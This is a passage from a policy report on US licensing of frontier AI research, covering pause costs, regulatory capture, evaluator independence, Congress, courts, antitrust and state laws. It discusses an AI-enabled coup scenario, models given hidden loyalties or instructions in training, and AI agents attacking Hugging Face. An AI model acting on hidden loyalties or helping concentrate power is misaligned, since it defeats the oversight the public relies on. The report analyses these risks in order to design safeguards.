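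| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach by the supplier |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | With 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the first three whether or not it uses the capacity. About $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and official approval. Anthropic would owe the remaining amount, about $682 billion, even if it stopped training new models.

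However, a pause in training would not leave the chips idle, at least at first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more capacity than it has. In the third quarter it rented an extra $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which was a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. During a pause, it could sell some of its research capacity to customers and rent less.

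A short pause might therefore cost little or even raise profits, but a long one would be expensive once rivals had better models. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second. If delaying a model kept revenue flat for one quarter instead of letting it grow at that rate again, the company would forgo about $8 billion. A single delay would probably cost less than that, because some growth comes from customers spending more on models they already use.

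Missing revenue targets can also make borrowing more expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion in notes to the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments. If Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount.

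Anthropic's stock market listing, the largest ever according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), added to the pressure against a pause. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the company's market value reached about $2 trillion. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the new shareholders cannot simply vote down a pause. But if a pause lowered the share price, the company would find it harder to raise money and keep staff. The opinion article on Common Dreams adds that once pension and index funds hold the shares, vast numbers of investors will have a reason to oppose any slowdown.

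Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's six-week training delay is consistent with that promise but doesn't test it, since a delay that short might do the company little harm.

Even if a law slowed every American developer equally, they would still be bound by take-or-pay contracts, which charge customers whether or not they use the service. The Common Dreams article proposes letting regulators order a pause that overrides these contracts. That would shift the loss to suppliers and lenders, giving them reason to fight the order. Broadcom, for instance, could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic failed to pay for leased equipment.

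Customers could also turn to Chinese models if every American developer slowed down, though ChinaTalk's article questions whether the lost revenue would necessarily go to Chinese companies. Data from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, gives some support to that doubt. In August, open models processed more than half of the text Vercel handled, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there.

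## Could the controls be abused or captured?

A government with the power to stop dangerous training runs can also stop those of its opponents, and officials might use control of AI to punish critics or stay in office. Leading companies might also help write the rules and use them to shut out competitors. The remedies for these two problems can conflict. Tight limits on officials' discretion protect companies from a vindictive government but also help companies with good lawyers resist an honest regulator.

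### Licences as a political weapon

American television stations need a federal licence, which they must renew periodically. In September 1972, during the Watergate investigation, President Nixon said on one of his tapes that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its stations' licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon contested the licences of the Post's Florida stations. The Post kept them after an expensive legal fight.

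An AI licence could give officials more leverage than broadcast licences did. Broadcasters renewed their licences every three years, whereas a frontier developer might need approval for several models a year. Officials could hurt a company that depends on new models for most of its revenue just by delaying approval. They could also hint that approval would come sooner if a chatbot answered political questions differently, which is the threat to free speech that Thierer fears. But rejecting licensing would not remove the danger, since the Pentagon didn't need a licensing law to take actions against Anthropic that one judge found to be unlawful retaliation.

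### Who could still refuse an order?

Some researchers fear that whoever commands the most capable AI could rule without other people's cooperation, which would be worse than political favouritism. Rulers have always needed others to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

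*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which soldiers and police restrain a government. It cannot badly mistreat the population they come from without risking their loyalty, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. An AI-enabled seizure of power might go like this:

1. The government gives AI systems work that soldiers, police and civil servants do now.
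2. A few people gain control over whom the systems obey. A president might have them built to follow his orders, insiders might hide instructions in them during training, or attackers might break in.
3. The people who used to do the work leave, or stay in jobs where their refusal no longer stops anything.
4. The group in control gives an order that those people would have refused, such as arresting the winners of an election.
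5. AI surveillance helps the government to predict protests and break them up before they grow.

| Who can refuse now | What they can block | What might replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | An attack on a parliament or a crowd | Autonomous weapons |
| Police and intelligence officers | Mass arrests and spying on opponents | Automated surveillance |
| Civil servants | Unlawful payments and false records | AI agents that run government offices |
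| Workers | Production, by going on strike | AI that does their jobs |
| AI researchers | Training a model to serve one faction | AI that does the research |

A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be refused or exposed by one of them. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all *N* participants go along is 0.99^*N*. That is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people, but about 90% for ten. Real conspirators choose loyal people and influence one another, so the calculation only illustrates why replacing people with machines could matter so much.

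Nobody has carried out such a coup, and replacing an army or a civil service would probably take years. Models trained to refuse unlawful orders could restore part of the lost check, provided the coup's planners did not control the training.

Leaving AI to private companies would not remove the risk either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their next model and start using it to gain power. Rules on internal deployment would make that harder to hide. The danger from government depends on what kind of control it has, because a state that owns the only frontier laboratory could command an AI workforce, while a regulator that can only stop companies could not.

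### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, identifies several ways in which merging the AGI work of the United States and its allies would concentrate power. The merged project would control more resources and have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

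A particular danger is that a model could have a secret loyalty, serving a person or group while appearing to serve its official users. Outside experts with comparable models might discover this, but a single project would leave few such experts.

To guard against abuse by a single project, the government might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access, or forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in news media. Hastings-Woodhouse would strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give dissenting staff a representative through whom they could pursue a complaint anonymously until it was resolved. Forethought argues against relying on such rules, because a very powerful project might ignore them. Competing companies share access and watch each other because they need to survive, whereas a monopoly would share access and allow scrutiny only while its rules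 required it.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but it warns against confidence either way. It expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights, and thinks regulation could restrain a race between several Western projects. Without that regulation, the case for several projects is weaker, because each is another chance for a reckless developer to lose control. Companies may also be less independent than they look if the same president decides who gets permits, contracts and chips.

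### The cartel charge

Companies could also gain lasting power by influencing their regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists this among the ways a temporary technical lead could become permanent dominance. Influence that gives an industry control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it is called regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

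The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the charge in more detail against Amodei's September essay. It argues that training frontier models is so expensive that a shared slowdown would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. Amodei wants a narrow antitrust exemption for some conversations about safety, and the companies could use those conversations to coordinate. Evaluators would catch any company that didn't keep to the slowdown. The article compares this with American railways, which once supported published rates because publication exposed secret discounts. Coordination with China might also restrain the cheap open-weight models that compete with Claude.

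A joint limit on better models resembles a cartel's limit on output. But a cartel and a sincere safety agreement would both need inspections, so the resemblance doesn't show what the companies want. A slowdown could hurt the leader most, because followers outside the rules could catch up. The cartel charge is therefore most convincing where a rule would bind newcomers as tightly as the leaders, or let companies discuss prices and products as well as safety.

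In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe AI is dangerous. Amodei has replied to critics by listing decisions such as delaying Mythos and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. People can sincerely support a rule that also makes them richer, so sincerity does not rule out capture.

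The best evidence of capture points to rules that are too weak, such as the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress. The bill would have overridden so much state law that thezvi did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. A company would have reason to promote such a bill if it wanted to escape strict state laws, but little reason if it wanted heavy regulation to crush start-ups.

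Companies can also gain influence by hiring people with public roles. Matt Clifford, who chairs a British government-backed innovation agency, has become Anthropic's director for international policy. Anthropic said he would take no part in agency matters that involved the company (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

### Anthropic's ties to its evaluators

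The American Conservative also alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to him and his company. It says METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed his hiring to Fortune (2025), which reported that he was working on the company's safety policy.

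The financial connection is less clear. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the research centre where METR began. METR's current list of funders does not name either organisation, but it ends with "many others". METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and *Why donate?* now rules out donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they provided less than half its funding.

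According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund the evaluator METR through related foundations. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune supports Coefficient Giving. He replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. Protos did not verify Bass's account. If the foundation does support METR, a donor to the evaluator would gain when Anthropic's share price rose, even if nobody personally profited.

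METR depends on AI companies in other ways. They give it large amounts of free use of their models, and they decide whether to invite it back. Barnes also acknowledged that METR has to compete with them for staff. None of this proves METR's findings are biased, and it has publicly reported weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity. The American Conservative's allegation that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years is wrong about the money. Anthropic does pay for Accenture's evaluation work for now, but it wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

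Accenture also has a conflict of interest that the article overlooks. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes conditions for independent evaluators that more than 100 AI researchers published on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership. Accenture plainly fails the condition that an evaluator have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

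### Small companies and open-weight developers

The American Conservative expects onerous rules to "strangle new companies in the cradle", but gives no costs or thresholds. A start-up that earns $20 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would need about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips running at half their top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training would cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

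| Rule | Main threshold | Does it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Yes, unless the start-up shows that its model is an exception |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | No |
| California's law | 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue over $500 million | No |
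| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25 operations | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Only if the model is very good at hacking, and then voluntarily |

Anthropic's own framework would therefore spare this competitor, but the Sanders-Casar bill, which most frontier developers would strongly dislike, would not. Amodei's law would protect start-ups only if Congress kept the financial conditions as well as the compute threshold. But with those conditions in place, a small company with an efficient method could build a dangerous model without supervision.

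Exemptions matter because many compliance costs do not fall in proportion to a company's size. Ten compliance staff at an assumed $300,000 each would cost the start-up 15% of its revenue. Anthropic's planned $1 billion for evaluation is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. That annual sum would be 40% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million. No law is likely to require a company of that size to spend so much, but even an evaluation team that cost far less could be a serious expense.

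A regulator that judged every model by its worst possible misuse would block more open-weight releases than closed ones, because developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released. Exemptions based on revenue don't solve this problem. Blocking more open-weight releases would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also help closed companies such as Anthropic sell their products.

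Restricting open-weight models could hurt defenders too. The American Conservative reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A regulator could reduce this harm by exempting any new model that is no more dangerous than one people can already download. Not all the leading companies want to suppress open-weight models, since Meta signed the White House accord and publishes some of its own.

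### Safeguards against abuse and capture

Under the defined administrative process that Amodei wants, officials would presumably have to name their legal grounds, show their evidence and answer by a deadline. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could hardly have met those requirements, because it left its national security concerns undefined. Procedure is less useful against capture, because American agencies usually have to consider public comments before they make a rule, and large companies can submit far more technical evidence than anyone else.

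Judicial review lets a company challenge a government decision before a judge outside the administration. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security and can be slow. The appeals court in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ruled nearly seven months after the designation, which is longer than some models stay at the frontier. Courts also protect companies better than the public, because a company can easily sue over a refused licence, while people who think an agency has approved a dangerous model may have no right to sue. A ruler who had already automated the police could ignore the judges.

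Competition between projects is the better defence against a coup, since rivals can expose a secret loyalty or refuse to take part. This defence works only while the projects remain independent. The antitrust exemption that Amodei wants could weaken it, so Congress would need to limit the exemption to named safety topics and require records of meetings held under it.

Independent auditors need separate funding, and a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can help. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because these changes were made together, the experiment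 does not show what separate funding would achieve alone. Measuring pollution is also much simpler than judging whether an AI model is safe. Still, AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators.

Placing supervisors inside a company does not guarantee that they will act. At Wells Fargo, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, knew of roughly 700 complaints about sales practices by January 2010. The agency did not fine the bank over those practices until 2016, and its own review found that it had missed opportunities to intervene. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Federal Reserve had stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason. Evaluators at AI companies would also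 need superiors willing to act on bad news. Moving evaluators between companies could keep them from growing too loyal to one.

OpenAI's programme shows how a company can limit even well-chosen evaluators. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that they can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds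 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. A law could protect such conversations and let evaluators choose whom to interview.

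Public reporting makes it harder for companies or officials to hide a finding, but somebody has to decide what stays secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that description of some of its talks, but said it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve full reports.

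As a compromise, Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. An evaluator can judge such removals better if it sees the unredacted text. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic.

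The government would have to publish its own decisions too. Its test of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it more strictly to companies they dislike. Even if the test stayed secret, officials could publish how long each review took and which companies faced restrictions, and let a court or congressional committee inspect the evidence.

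## Do governments have the law, the votes and the staff?

An American law to license AI research would have to pass both houses of Congress, overcome a hostile president's veto and withstand legal challenges. An agency would then need enough experts to apply it. Most frontier developers are American, so these obstacles would limit an international agreement too. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, the same share needed to override a veto.

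### The arithmetic of Congress

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still open in late November. The Minnesota race went to a recount, and the two Louisiana races go to runoffs on 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

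| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The last column assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill. If a tenth of House Democrats opposed it, overriding a veto would take 57 Republican votes.

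It may be possible to persuade four Republican senators to vote for a licensing law. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation but far apart on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley have pushed for action on AI. But members with similar attitudes to regulation in general may still disagree about a licensing law, especially one that their own president opposes.

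An override looks much harder. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. 80,000 Hours thinks that at today's level of concern, supporters could win the extra Republican votes they need only by weakening the rules until they were not especially useful.

Democrats also have to agree on a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several besides the Sanders-Casar ban. Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, and Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that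 "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A special House committee on AI could coordinate these efforts, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

### Ways around a veto

The president has to sign or veto a bill as a whole, so lawmakers attach disputed measures to bills the president needs, such as the annual defence bill and the bills that keep the government funded. For example, Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to add chip export limits to the defence bill for 2027, and that the House leaders of both parties support the idea. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

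Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. But most Republicans wanted that bill. They might not vote to override a veto of one that also created a licensing agency, and negotiators tend to drop any provision that endangers the rest of the bill. More money for CAISI, the federal testing centre, would be easier to add, and 80,000 Hours suggests starting with that.

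Congress can also act without passing a law. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it rejects, and committees can make company staff testify under oath. Committees could ask which models each developer is training, how much computing power it is using, and whether it has withheld embarrassing safety test results. The answers could give outsiders some of the figures they need to judge how fast AI is speeding up its own development, though a hearing cannot stop a training run.

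80,000 Hours, which wants a slowdown, doubts that these routes are enough. It guesses that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, would take another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. It therefore wants supporters to draft careful legislation now, before angry legislators who know little about AI have to write it in a few weeks.

### What voters want

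Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and by comfortable margins:

- The AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September, asked about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought it too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".
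- An October report on a national survey, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The first figure had risen six points since December 2025.
- A telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, taken on 7–15 October, asked whether the government should do more to regulate the use of AI "rather than the companies regulating themselves". Nearly seven in ten said yes, including 61% of Republicans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The margin of error was 3.1 points.

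None of these questions asked about licensing research or accepting a slower pace if China did not slow down. The AP-NORC poll comes closest to testing that trade-off. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

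In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs and 33% of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Politicians may therefore find it easier to defend a licensing law as protection against hacking than against extinction.

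It is harder to tell how much the issue affects votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the question didn't separate AI from data centres, and voters could name other major factors too. In a Wisconsin poll, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Navigator Research also found that AI ranked below inflation and the economy. A member of Congress who voted against licensing might therefore lose few votes, even if most constituents disagreed.

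Voters also don't have much faith in the people who would write the law. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry to regulate it.

### What the president can do alone

Trump could restrict some AI research without Congress. His administration's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as an export. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so a control on advanced training methods could act as a licensing requirement for much of their research. The control would not restrict a team made up entirely of Americans.

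He can also set terms for companies that sell to the government. A national security memorandum of 5 June requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though they can grant limited waivers. These terms mostly affect how the military and intelligence agencies use finished models. The Defense Production Act gives the president further powers over contracts and supplies.

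But a president cannot create a general licence for domestic research, or make unlicensed training a crime, without a law that allows it. Presidential orders are also easy to reverse, as when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules. A developer planning several years ahead could reasonably expect the next president to change the rules again.

### What the courts might strike down

The First Amendment would probably protect publishing research more strongly than training a model. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. Another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still let the government restrict code because of what it did when someone ran it. A training run on 10,000 chips looks more like an activity than a statement, so a law regulating training runs above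 a compute threshold would have a fair chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

Courts would be more likely to strike down a rule that researchers must get permission before publishing a training method. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and American courts rarely allow one. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A ban on research topics, such as the one in the Scher draft, would face the same legal objection and the same practical problem that others may publish the material anyway. The law is less clear about model weights, which people can publish as a file but also run as software.

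Property law is a smaller obstacle to licensing than to nationalization. When a regulation reduces the value of a business, courts weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the rule. Anthropic could point to the computing contracts it cannot cancel, but it would have trouble claiming that the rule was unexpected, since its chief executive has asked for a law that could stop its training. Disclosing a company's data is riskier for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential.

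Administrative law could slow a regulator down even if nobody challenged its powers. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan supports this process as a protection against regulatory capture, but says it prevents an agency from rewriting binding rules at will. She gives the example of a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled how to define an incident that companies must report.

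The Supreme Court has also made it riskier for Congress to leave the details to an agency. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has needed clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. After *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. If a statute told officials to license "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, companies could argue for years about what it covered. A precise definition would be safer in court, but it would go out of date as training methods improved. Congress could reduce both problems by setting an initial threshold in the statute and stating how far the agency may move it and on what evidence.

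### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months. Their customers would have to keep using older products, and neither company would fear losing customers to the other. Prosecutors could compare this to an agreement between factories to limit output, which courts usually rule illegal without considering whether it had any benefits. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

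Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agree among themselves to pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that a pause is different because it prevents a catastrophe, but they could be held liable if a court disagreed.

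Companies already have some options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can pause on its own, and they can lobby together for a law that slows everyone. They can also develop common safety tests, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. The antitrust risk is greater if a standard also determines when members may train or release a model. In September, state legislators asked developers for a mutually agreed pacing framework, but their request alone could not protect the companies from federal antitrust law. A state can provide that protection only if it clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what the companies do.

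An antitrust exemption would have to cover the agreement to delay as well as the conversations leading to it. A 1984 law, the National Cooperative Research Act, reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures can face, but Congress wrote it to encourage joint research, not to help companies limit research. A useful exemption would let a federal official approve each agreement, block private lawsuits as well as prosecution, and expire unless Congress renewed it. It would not bind European competition authorities. If Congress itself set the pace of research, companies would need no agreement, because each would only have to obey the law.

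### State laws and the attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have acted while Congress has not. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must protect whistleblowers and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

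The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This probably helps explain why California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to OpenAI's June blueprint, Illinois's SB 315 shares core requirements with the California and New York laws, but Khan warns that existing rules, including the state laws, do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission to train a model.

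The Trump administration has tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. A president cannot do this by order, though Congress can by statute. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and withheld some federal broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that federal rules already displace parts of laws like Colorado's. Colorado had replaced its law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The administration's pressure may therefore have some effect even where its legal power is doubtful.

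Technology companies argue that conflicting state rules are expensive. Their trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and claims that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions. Congress has not been persuaded so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

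The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and somebody would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter. States may act before this is settled. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

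### The public testers

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 33 people if the centre spent nothing on computing power.

| Body | Resources | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it stop a model's release? |
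|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | No | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, through the Commission's powers | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

The British institute has more money and experts but relies on companies' consent. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers, though its lawyers, economists and policy staff also work on matters other than frontier models. No body in the table has both the British institute's resources and the Commission's powers.

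CAISI has been unstable as well as small. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its findings. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that politicians could then soften a bad result more easily.

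How many staff licensing would need depends on what requires a licence. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted four new models a year, and ten reviewers spent three months on each model, the 20 reviews would need 50 full-time reviewers. Six embedded evaluators at each company would bring the total to 80 people and the cost to $24 million a year, excluding computers, which is more than twice CAISI's present budget. If the law also covered altered versions of models, and each company made 50 submissions a year instead of four, licensing would need 655 people and about $197 million a year.

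Congress could afford either sum. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024 to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors and many other users of nuclear material. It recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that a bill by Obernolte would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and that he hopes the House will pass it before the new Congress meets. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately after authorising it.

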